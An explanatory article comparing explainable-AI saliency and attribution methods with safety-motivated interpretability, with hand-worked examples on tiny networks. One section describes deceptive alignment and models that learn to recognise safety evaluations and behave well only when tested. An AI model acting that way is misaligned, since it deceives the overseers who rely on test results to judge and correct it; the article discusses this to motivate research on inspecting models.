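# Saliency maps and safety-motivated interpretability: how two approaches to explaining neural networks diverged in the late 2010s

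## Two reasons to look inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. People design the form of those steps, but a training procedure sets the numbers in them, and nobody writes down what the finished program does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a network has learned and why it produces its outputs.

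In the 2010s, two groups of researchers began trying to explain the workings of neural networks for different reasons. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), a programme that took shape from about 2015, wanted to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to users, affected people and regulators. Their best-known product is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a given output. AI safety researchers worried that a system might learn aims or ways of reasoning that its designers never intended, and still perform well for as long as anyone was checking. By 2020 they were building their own methods. Both groups have since struggled to tell explanations that are true of the network from ones that only look right.

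### How a network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixels and the last produces a score for each possible label. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input.

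Take a network far smaller than any in use, which reads only two pixels of a chest scan: one inside the lung, with brightness L, and one in the corner of the picture, with brightness C, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons and one output:

score = 2 × ReLU(L − 0.2) + 3 × ReLU(C − 0.5)

The 2 and the 3 are weights, and the −0.2 and −0.5 are biases. Each pixel also enters its neuron with a weight of 1. The network labels a scan "diseased" if the score exceeds 0.5. A scan with L = 0.6 and C = 0.3 gives the lung neuron an activation of 0.4. The corner neuron's sum is −0.2, which ReLU turns to zero. The score is therefore 0.8, so the network labels the scan "diseased".

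The gradient of the score lists, for each input, how fast the score would change if that input changed slightly. For this scan it is 2 for the lung pixel and 0 for the corner pixel, since a slightly brighter corner would still leave the corner neuron at zero. Gradients are easy to get because a backward pass through a trained network yields them without any change to the network, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Training also uses gradients, but of the network's error rather than the score. It measures the error on example scans, computes how that error would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

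The two-neuron network is easy to read because its formula fits on one line and its inputs have names. Real networks are much larger. A scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, and if 1,000 neurons each took in every pixel, the first layer alone would have a billion weights. Engineers can reduce this number, but it stays large. The weights also have no labels, and the designers cannot supply them because they chose the training procedure, not its result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Examining neurons one at a time does not help much either, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and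 cars.

### One scan, two questions

Suppose a hospital runs a full-sized relative of this network, and the network labels one patient's scan "diseased". The patient, the doctor who must decide whether to act on the label, and perhaps a regulator who suspects that the software treats some patients unfairly all want to know why this scan received that label. XAI usually answers with a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that one output. For an image, software can display the scores as a saliency map. This is a post-hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that nobody designed to be understandable. In the two-pixel network, the gradient already serves as a crude attribution, and it is a fair one for the scan above, where the lung pixel mattered and the corner pixel did not.

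A safety researcher asks what rule the same network learned, and whether that rule would fail, or work against the designers, in untested cases. A healthy patient's scan might have L = 0.1, and C = 0.9 because a technician placed a bright letter in the corner. The lung neuron's activation is then zero, the corner neuron's is 0.4, and the score is 1.2, so the network again labels the scan "diseased". Training could plausibly produce such a rule, for example if the hospital with the sickest patients was also the one that put letters on its scans. The explanation of the earlier scan was correct, but it did not show that a bright corner alone could produce this label.

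More testing helps only if the tests happen to include the right cases. Deleting the corner neuron does not change the output for any scan whose corner is darker than 0.5, so a test set of such scans, however large, cannot distinguish a network that uses only the lungs from one that also uses the letters. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models can produce the same outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. They add that, unless someone examines the internals, the difference may become apparent only when the model fails in use.

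XAI researchers describe part of this contrast as local versus global interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application, and global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general. They suggest that people need local explanations to justify a decision and global ones to detect bias or to do science. In medical imaging, global explanations can reveal whether a model has learned an artifact instead of the object of interest, but they are so hard to obtain that people traditionally settle for explaining individual cases, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023). This difficulty has some theoretical basis. One way to explain a model is to find the smallest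 set of input parts that determines its output regardless of what the other parts contain. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that even for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, this is harder to do globally than for a single input.

Explaining many scans and adding up the results is often sensible in practice, and it would expose the corner neuron once the collection included a scan with a bright corner. But it doesn't fully answer the safety researcher because, like testing, it covers only the scans in the collection. The number of possible million-pixel images in 256 shades of grey has about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of these images are visual noise, but the ones a hospital might plausibly produce are still far too many to list. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that for complex tasks the system is "almost never completely testable", and they give this as a reason to want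 explanations.

The two questions also call for different standards of success. An explanation for the patient fails if its reader cannot follow it. It should be short and in familiar terms, and a doctor at the bedside may have only a minute for it. The safety researcher wants to check a system, so an explanation can take a specialist three weeks to work through, as long as it leads to true claims about what the network will do.

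The patient and the doctor can treat the network as a faulty instrument, which may make odd errors but makes them whether or not anyone is looking. Safety researchers do not want to assume this about every system. Suppose the bright corner distinguished scans in clinical use from scans in the test set, instead of marking one hospital. The corner neuron would then stay at zero throughout the tests and become active in the clinic. In a scan reader this would be an accident, but in a system capable of planning, the same arrangement could serve an aim. In the extreme case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because it is pursuing a different aim. Barez and colleagues describe a milder and more general problem, in which a model that passes a safety evaluation may only have learned to recognise the signs of an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. Good behaviour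 in tests is then weak evidence, and more of it adds little.

The main argument for looking inside a network is that tests can confirm that a model has some capability but cannot establish that it lacks one. For Barez and colleagues, the cases that require studying the mechanism include showing that a capability is absent, detecting intentions hidden from the outputs, and guaranteeing behaviour beyond the tested inputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, similarly argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which XAI has failed to show because it has proceeded by divide and conquer. The argument establishes that this understanding is needed, but not that anyone can achieve it. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis of internals often finds one pathway behind a behaviour and misses others. Someone who stopped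 after finding the lung neuron would run the same risk.

The two approaches differ in their aims, but the same person can hold both aims. Doshi-Velez and Kim, writing in the XAI literature, listed safety among their reasons for interpretability and cited a 2016 paper on it by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Wojciech Samek, who had helped devise an early attribution method, later argued with Przemyslaw Biecek that XAI itself contains two cultures. *Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) describes one culture that explains models to customers and patients and values simplicity, and another that explains them to developers looking for faults and values accuracy. It argues that the second culture gets too little attention and matters for safety. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits, small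 groups of connected features inside a network, from saliency methods. But researchers who had adopted his term later began using gradient-based attribution too.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

One saliency map of the healthy patient's scan might highlight the lung, and another the bright letter in the corner. A doctor would probably find the lung map more sensible, since lung disease occurs in the lungs, but that map is false because the lung neuron contributed nothing to the score.

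*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the standard terms plausibility, for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, for how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge would have been more cautious if the explanation had looked absurd.

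Showing an explanation to an expert, the natural way to check it, does not test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people already knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation, so their approval measures only plausibility. Comparing an explanation with an expert's answer has the same problem. In medical imaging, evaluators sometimes score an explanation by how much it overlaps with the region a specialist has outlined as the tumour. Biecek and Samek object that a poor overlap may result from a flaw in the model rather than in the explanation. The map of the letter would score badly by this measure even though it correctly showed what the model used.

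Even if people do better work with the explanations than without them, the explanations may not show how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that reads text and highlights words as its explanation. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon trust the outputs that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though the highlights are irrelevant to how the model reached its output. The case is contrived, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect.

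Testing explanations on users may also push the whole field in the wrong direction. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user. People trust explanations that agree with what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, an evaluation based on their reactions can favor explanations that share the mistake. Researchers then publish the methods that score best and build new ones on them. Herman presented this as a risk, not a finding, but it is believable. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a system that aims to convince people has different interests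 from the person who wants to understand it. This is close to the worry that makes safety researchers suspicious of a system in the first place.

Researchers must therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by erasing the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary across tasks and models; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model, loses information, and so will fail to match it on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and regions of the input an explanation is faithful enough to use. This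 approach suits the patient fairly well, since she only needs an explanation that holds for scans like hers. It is less useful to the safety researcher, who is interested in unusual inputs, because an explanation can be faithful on nearly every scan in the archive and still leave out the corner neuron.

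## How saliency maps and feature attributions are computed, 2013 to 2017

Researchers proposed most of the well-known attribution methods between 2013 and 2017. Each method is a recipe for turning a network and an input into a list of scores, and on a small enough network anyone can carry it out by hand. The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which can stand for the brightness of two pixels:

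f = 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2) − 1 × ReLU(x1 − x2)

The sum neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2), raises the score, and the difference neuron, ReLU(x1 − x2), lowers it. The difference neuron is active only when x1 is brighter than x2. At the input (3, 1) the two neurons' activations are 4 and 2, so f = 8 − 2 = 6. Several methods also need a baseline input, which represents the absence of features. Here it is (0, 0), an all-black picture, for which f = 0.

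The task is to work out how much each pixel contributed to the network's output of 6. Wang and colleagues point out that this problem has infinitely many solutions, because every feature needs a score but only one output constrains those scores. Each method therefore needs an additional assumption about what counts as a contribution.

### The gradient and its variants

The simplest method uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

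S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

One way to compute a saliency map is to take the gradient of one label's score with respect to the image's pixels. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its entry in that gradient. In a colour image each pixel has three entries, and the method uses the largest absolute value.

One backward pass gives the gradient. In the two-pixel network, the pass starts with a signal of 1 at the output, which is multiplied by the output weights to give 2 at the sum neuron and −1 at the difference neuron. Both neurons are active, so both signals continue to the pixels, each multiplied by the weight connecting the pixel to the neuron. Pixel x1 receives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, and x2 receives 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. The gradient is (1, 3), so brightening x2 slightly would raise the score three times as fast as brightening x1. These numbers don't add up to the score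 of 6, and needn't, because they describe how the score would change rather than how it was produced.

Simonyan and colleagues supported their method with example maps and an entry in a 2013 object localization contest. They treated the pixels in the top 5% of saliency as probable object and those in the bottom 30% as probable background, used a colour segmentation program to fill in the rest, and drew a box around the result. The method's error was 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winning entry's error was 29.9%, but it was trained on object locations, while this network was trained only on image labels. The group's own entry from the year before, which also used locations, had an error of 50.0%. The maps therefore tend to fall on the object, although the segmentation program also contributed to the localization result. This does not establish that the network relied on those pixels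 to choose its label.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had published a related method, DeconvNet, a month earlier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It was designed to show which pattern in an image had activated a particular neuron deep in a network. DeconvNet keeps that neuron's activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and runs the layers in reverse until it reaches the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as computing a gradient. The two differ at the ReLUs, where the gradient blocks the backward signal if the neuron was inactive for this image, while DeconvNet blocks the signal if it is negative, whether or not the neuron was active.

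The two-neuron scan reader described earlier shows how the gradient and DeconvNet's rule differ. For the scan with a dark corner, the corner neuron was inactive and the gradient was (2, 0). DeconvNet's rule would give (2, 3), because the signal of 3 arriving at the corner neuron is positive. The corner pixel would get the higher score even though it contributed nothing.

Zeiler and Fergus backed their DeconvNet visualizations with experiments. The visualizations revealed flaws in the first two layers of a leading network, and after they changed the size and spacing of its filters, it classified images more accurately. They also slid a grey square across three test images and recorded the output at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped, and if a ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". The neurons they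 studied also became less active when the square covered the region DeconvNet had highlighted for them. In a picture of a car, though, DeconvNet showed that the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer was the text on the car, while the grey square showed that the label depended most on the wheel, so the feature that produces the strongest activation may not be the one that determines the network's answer.

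DeconvNet worked poorly on networks without max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) had built such a network in *Striving for Simplicity*, and they introduced guided backpropagation to examine it. This method combines the two ReLU rules, so a signal passes only if the neuron was active and the signal itself is positive. In the two-pixel network, the 2 at the sum neuron passes and the −1 at the difference neuron does not. Each pixel then receives 2 × 1, and the result is (2, 2). The pixels get the same score because the only neuron that treats them differently no longer contributes. Wang and colleagues list the method's inability to identify negative influences as a clear drawback.

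Springenberg and colleagues noted that guided backpropagation does not compute a true gradient. They defended it by showing that its pictures were visibly sharper than those from DeconvNet and the plain gradient. This was the weakest evidence behind any of the early methods, since tracing the outlines in a photograph of a dog would also produce a sharp picture of a dog. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later found that guided backpropagation's maps barely change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

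### Dividing up the score

A gradient describes a small change to the image, but a doctor who asks why a scan received a score of 6 may want an account of the 6 itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Samek helped devise, was meant to provide one. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, required the scores, which they called relevances, to have the same total in every layer. The output starts with all of the relevance, and each neuron j hands its share R_j down to the neurons or pixels i that feed it. The basic rule divides it in proportion to what each of them put in:

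R(i←j) = (x_i × w_ij / Σ_h x_h × w_hj) × R_j

Here x_i is the activation of i (or the brightness, if i is a pixel) and w_ij is the weight of the connection from i to j. In the two-pixel network, the sum neuron contributed 8 to the output and the difference neuron contributed −2, so those are their relevances. The sum neuron received 3 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it passes 6 of its relevance to x1 and 2 to x2. The difference neuron received 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, a total of 2, so it passes 3/2 of its −2 to x1, which is −3, and −1/2 of it to x2, which is +1. The totals are 6 − 3 = 3 for x1 and 2 + 1 = 3 for x2, so LRP gives (3, 3).

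The basic rule can produce enormous values when the sum in the denominator is close to zero, so Bach and colleagues proposed two variants. One adds a small constant to the denominator, which loses some relevance. The other handles positive and negative inputs separately, with adjustable factors. If the factors are set so that only positive inputs count, the sum neuron receives the whole 6 and passes 4.5 to x1 and 1.5 to x2. These scores also add up to 6, but they make x1 three times as important as x2. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints and said that different algorithms with different results could satisfy them. They also gave a rule that meets the conservation requirement but produces nonsense, because every pixel's score has the same sign as the output.

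The researchers tested LRP on handwritten digits by inverting black and white pixels and recording the network's score for the correct digit. The score fell quickly when they inverted the most relevant pixels first, and slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero. Some of the important pixels were blank. For example, the empty space at the top of a 4 counts in its favour, because a closed loop there would make it a 9. A test that only checked whether the relevant pixels lay on the pen strokes would have penalised LRP for finding this. Pixel flipping is better evidence than visual appeal because it measures the network's response and doesn't rely only on a viewer's judgement. The test was still fairly easy, because it compared the important pixels with unimportant and randomly chosen ones, and the researchers acknowledged that digits may have favoured their method.

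### Explaining with regions instead of pixels

All of these methods need access to the inside of the network, and they return one score per pixel, which may be more than a person can take in. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted explanations that were short and that would work for any model, including ones that are not neural networks. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), treats the model as a black box. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and feeds each altered version to the model. Then it fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few patches, to the outputs:

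explanation = the g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z'))² + Ω(g)

In this formula, z is an altered image and z' is the list of patches still present in it. The weight π(z) is larger for images closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in practice limits the number of patches in the explanation.

In the two-pixel network, each pixel can be a patch and "greyed out" can mean zero. The model's output is 6 with both pixels, 3 with x1 alone, 2 with x2 alone and 0 with neither. No weighted sum fits all four exactly, because 3 + 2 is not 6. If the versions with one pixel missing count half as much as the original, the best fit gives x1 a weight of 3.4 and x2 a weight of 2.4, which add up to 5.8 rather than 6. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model is highly non-linear near the input. They also noted that explanations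 of this form can't express some rules at all. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" bases its answer on the colour of the whole image, which no selection of patches can capture.

The LIME researchers tested their method more thoroughly than earlier researchers had tested theirs. In one experiment, they used text classifiers simple enough that they knew which words (at most ten) each prediction depended on, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. In another, they used a classifier trained to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, was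 less accurate on the original posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the websites (69.0%). Most of the crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions chose the second for real use, although the first was more accurate on the original posts.

In the LIME paper's best-known experiment, the researchers trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same images with LIME explanations, 3 trusted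 the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

The trial shows that a correct explanation can change people's minds about a bad model, but it is much weaker evidence that LIME's explanations are correct in general. Every student saw the explanations after one attempt at the same questions, and no comparison group had a second look without them or saw maps from another method. A program that highlighted the background of every photograph would probably have done about as well. Ribeiro and colleagues noted the small sample. The experiment in which the words each model used were known is better evidence of faithfulness, though its models were far simpler than the ones people need explained.

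Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, also scores regions, but uses the inside of the network to do it. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. The output of a convolutional layer is therefore a stack of small pictures, or channels, each showing where one filter responded. An earlier method, CAM, added up the channels of the last such layer, weighted by their importance for the label, but it only worked on networks with a particular kind of pooling layer near the end. Grad-CAM removed this restriction by taking the weights from the gradient. In the notation of Wang and colleagues:

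map = ReLU(Σ_k ω_k × A_k), where ω_k = the average of ∂f/∂A_k over all positions

A_k is the k-th channel. The ReLU removes regions that count against the label. The map is coarse because little of the original resolution remains by the last convolutional layer. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to a grid of 6 by 6. The two-pixel network has no convolutional layer, but its two neurons can be treated as two channels with one position each. Their weights are then 2 and −1, and the map has one cell, with the value 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6. Grad-CAM would highlight the whole image and could not divide the 6 between the two pixels. For finer detail, some researchers use Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the one from guided backpropagation. The finer detail comes from guided backpropagation, which has the weakest support of the methods.

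### From gradient times input to Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient also ignores how bright a pixel is. A steep slope at a nearly black pixel gives the pixel a high saliency, even though it can have added little to the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described a simple remedy, multiplying each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value. This gives (3 × 1, 1 × 3) = (3, 3), the same as LRP's basic rule. They proved that the two methods agree if the activation functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does, and LRP's rule takes account of the biases. The intermediate denominators in LRP then cancel from one layer to the next, leaving the gradient times the input.

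The product estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero. For x2 the estimate is exact, since f(3, 0) = 3. For x1 it is off by 1, since f(0, 1) = 2 and the score actually falls by 4. Shrikumar and colleagues said that multiplying by the input substantially improves saliency maps, and pointed to example images. The improvement is hard to interpret, because multiplying any map by the input image makes it look more like that image.

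A more serious problem remained. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network's output depends only on x, rising from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then staying flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based saliency method gives x no credit, even though only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. Adebayo and colleagues later wrote that multiplying the gradient by the input can address it, while *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) says it does not. The 2017 paper is right in this case, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

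Shrikumar and colleagues proposed their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. A difference can be large even where the gradient is zero. They tested DeepLIFT on artificial DNA sequences that were labeled positive only if two particular patterns both appeared. In their example, DeepLIFT found both patterns, while the gradient-based scores missed one. DeepLIFT also gives (3, 3) on the two-pixel network when the reference is (0, 0).

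Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by following the gradient all the way from the baseline x' to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average slope along a straight line between the two images. Programs approximate it by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. For the one-input network, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the correct change in output. In the two-pixel network, x1 is three times as bright as x2 at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so both neurons are active throughout and the gradient is always (1, 3). The scores are therefore (3, 3). Integrated Gradients always agrees with gradient times input for a ReLU network without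 biases and an all-zero baseline. The two usually differ in real networks, which have biases.

The choice of baseline can change the scores. With (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the output at the baseline is 4, so only 2 points are left to explain. The scores are (2, 0), because only x1 changes along the line and x2 has the same value in both images. For the same reason, a black baseline gives a black pixel a score of zero however the network uses it, which is a problem if a diagnosis depends on a dark area in a scan. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with an output close to zero, such as a black image in object recognition, but added that this alone does not make a baseline good.

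### The case for axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues broke with the earlier papers mainly in how they justified their method. If someone alters the pixels with the highest scores and the output hardly moves, the attribution may be wrong. But the altered image may also be so unlike the training data that the network behaves oddly on it, or the network may have been relying on something strange all along. They reported that no empirical test they could think of separated these explanations. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have:

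- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature on which the output never depends gets zero. (Sensitivity)
- Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built. (Implementation invariance)
- The scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. (Completeness)
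- If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. (Linearity)
- Two features that play identical roles and have identical values get identical scores. (Symmetry)

The plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation fail the first axiom because of saturation. LRP and DeepLIFT fail the second, although LRP's basic rule satisfies it when it reduces to gradient times input. The version of LRP that counts only positive inputs does not. Suppose we add two neurons to the two-pixel network, 8 × ReLU(x2) and −8 × ReLU(x2). They cancel, so the output is unchanged for every input. At (3, 1), however, the positive inputs to the output are now 8 from the sum neuron and 8 from a new neuron, so each is assigned half of the output of 6. The pixel scores change from (4.5, 1.5) to (2.25, 3.75), which reverses their ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues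 considered this a practical problem because two training runs could end with different weights that compute the same function.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness makes the size of a score meaningful. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three points of the output, whereas a gradient of 3 is only a rate of change. The linearity axiom matters when, for example, several models vote. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that each feature's score should then be the weighted sum of its scores in the individual models.

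Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, it is the only one that preserves symmetry. Because the proof covers only single-path methods, it does not show that Integrated Gradients is the correct method in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different combinations of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, and that each combination fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance. Wang and colleagues add that such axioms may be necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be meaningful.

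### Averaging over noise and over orderings

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled. SmoothGrad (2017) was an attempt to reduce this noise by averaging. It adds random noise g to the image N times, computes a map E for each copy, and takes the mean:

E_smooth(x) = (1/N) × Σ E(x + g_n), for n from 1 to N

In the two-pixel network, small noise leaves both neurons active, so the gradient is (1, 3) for every copy. Larger noise will sometimes make x2 brighter than x1, which makes the difference neuron inactive and changes the gradient to (2, 2). If this happens in two copies out of ten, SmoothGrad gives (1.2, 2.8). The result is the average slope in a neighbourhood of the image, so it depends on the size of the neighbourhood the user chooses.

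SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, averages over something else. It approximates Shapley values, which come from the economic problem of dividing a joint cost or profit fairly among several participants. The features enter one at a time, each changing from its baseline value to its actual value, and each gets credit for the change in output when it enters. Because the order matters, the Shapley value is the average over all n! orders in which n features can enter:

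φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ over orders of [f(with i and the features before it) − f(with only the features before it)]

Two pixels can enter in two orders. If x1 enters first, the output goes from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(3, 0) = 3 and then to f(3, 1) = 6, so each pixel gets 3. If x2 enters first, the output goes from 0 to f(0, 1) = 2 and then to 6, so x2 gets 2 and x1 gets 4. Averaged over both orders, x1 gets 3.5 and x2 gets 2.5. LIME's scores would approach the same values if the versions with a missing pixel had less and less weight.

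An exact calculation is infeasible for most images. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that evaluating even one ordering of them would take 10,000 runs of the network. They also suspected that images with some pixels missing might differ too much from the training data for the network's outputs to be reliable.

The table gives the scores that each method assigns in the two-pixel network, with the settings used above.

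| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| LRP, positive inputs only | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| LIME | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both account for the full 6, use the same baseline, and satisfy every axiom in the list, but Integrated Gradients gives the two pixels equal credit while Shapley values give x1 more. They differ because of how they treat the difference neuron. Raising x2 weakens this neuron, which raises the score, but only if x1 has already made the neuron active. The neuron is always active along the straight line used by Integrated Gradients, so x2 gets full credit for this effect. In the Shapley calculation, x2 gets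 that credit in only one of the two orders.

The gap can be much wider. The function min(x1, x2) returns the smaller of its inputs. At (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley method gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues called preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". This seems right, and it is an important concession, since they had turned to axioms because experiments could not settle which method was best.

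### What the scores leave out

Even if everyone agreed on a method, an attribution would do little more than rank the parts of one input. At (3, 1), the much simpler function x1 + 3 × x2 has the same output, gradient, and Integrated Gradients scores as the two-pixel network. But if the pixels trade places, making the input (1, 3), the network's output is 8 and the simpler function's is 10. Nobody could predict this difference from the scores at (3, 1), because they don't include the network's rule that x1 only counts against the label when it is the brighter pixel.

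The scores also don't identify what the network detected in the highlighted area. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a student as having understood the wolf classifier if the student mentioned snow or the background. They described the classifier as answering "wolf" when there was snow or just a light background at the bottom of the picture. A highlighted patch of snow could mean that the classifier detects snow or that it detects any light background. Someone who concluded that it had learned to recognise snow might expect it to classify a husky on pale sand correctly, but it would probably answer "wolf".

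Part of this limitation is deliberate, because implementation invariance requires an attribution to ignore how a network computes its output. That is reasonable if the aim is to divide up credit for a decision. It also hides no difference in behaviour, since networks that agree on every input are equally safe or unsafe. But nobody can check every input. Someone could use the sum and difference neurons to work out the network's behaviour at (1, 3) without running it, and a method that satisfies this axiom cannot reveal those neurons.

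## Explainable AI as a programme for user trust and legal accountability, since 2015

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, designed its Explainable AI programme around the person who would read the explanations. The attribution formulas don't refer to this person. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and paid for research from 2017 to 2021. In the same years, European lawmakers and judges were working out what explanation a company owes to someone affected by an automated decision.

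### DARPA's end user

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), is aimed at "an end user who depends on decisions, recommendations, or actions" of an AI system. One example is an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity in large amounts of video and other data, with many false alarms. The analyst must decide which recommendations to follow up. Another is a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions, including ones its designers did not foresee.

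The day after the call appeared, the programme's manager presented it to possible applicants. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six things a user would want to know: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. A saliency map addresses at most the first two. The other four concern the system's general behaviour, so DARPA wanted more than explanations of single outputs. Its interest in when a system fails overlaps with that of safety researchers. But Gunning had in mind a system that works with its user and sometimes makes mistakes, and none of his six questions is about whether it has learned an aim its designers did not intend.

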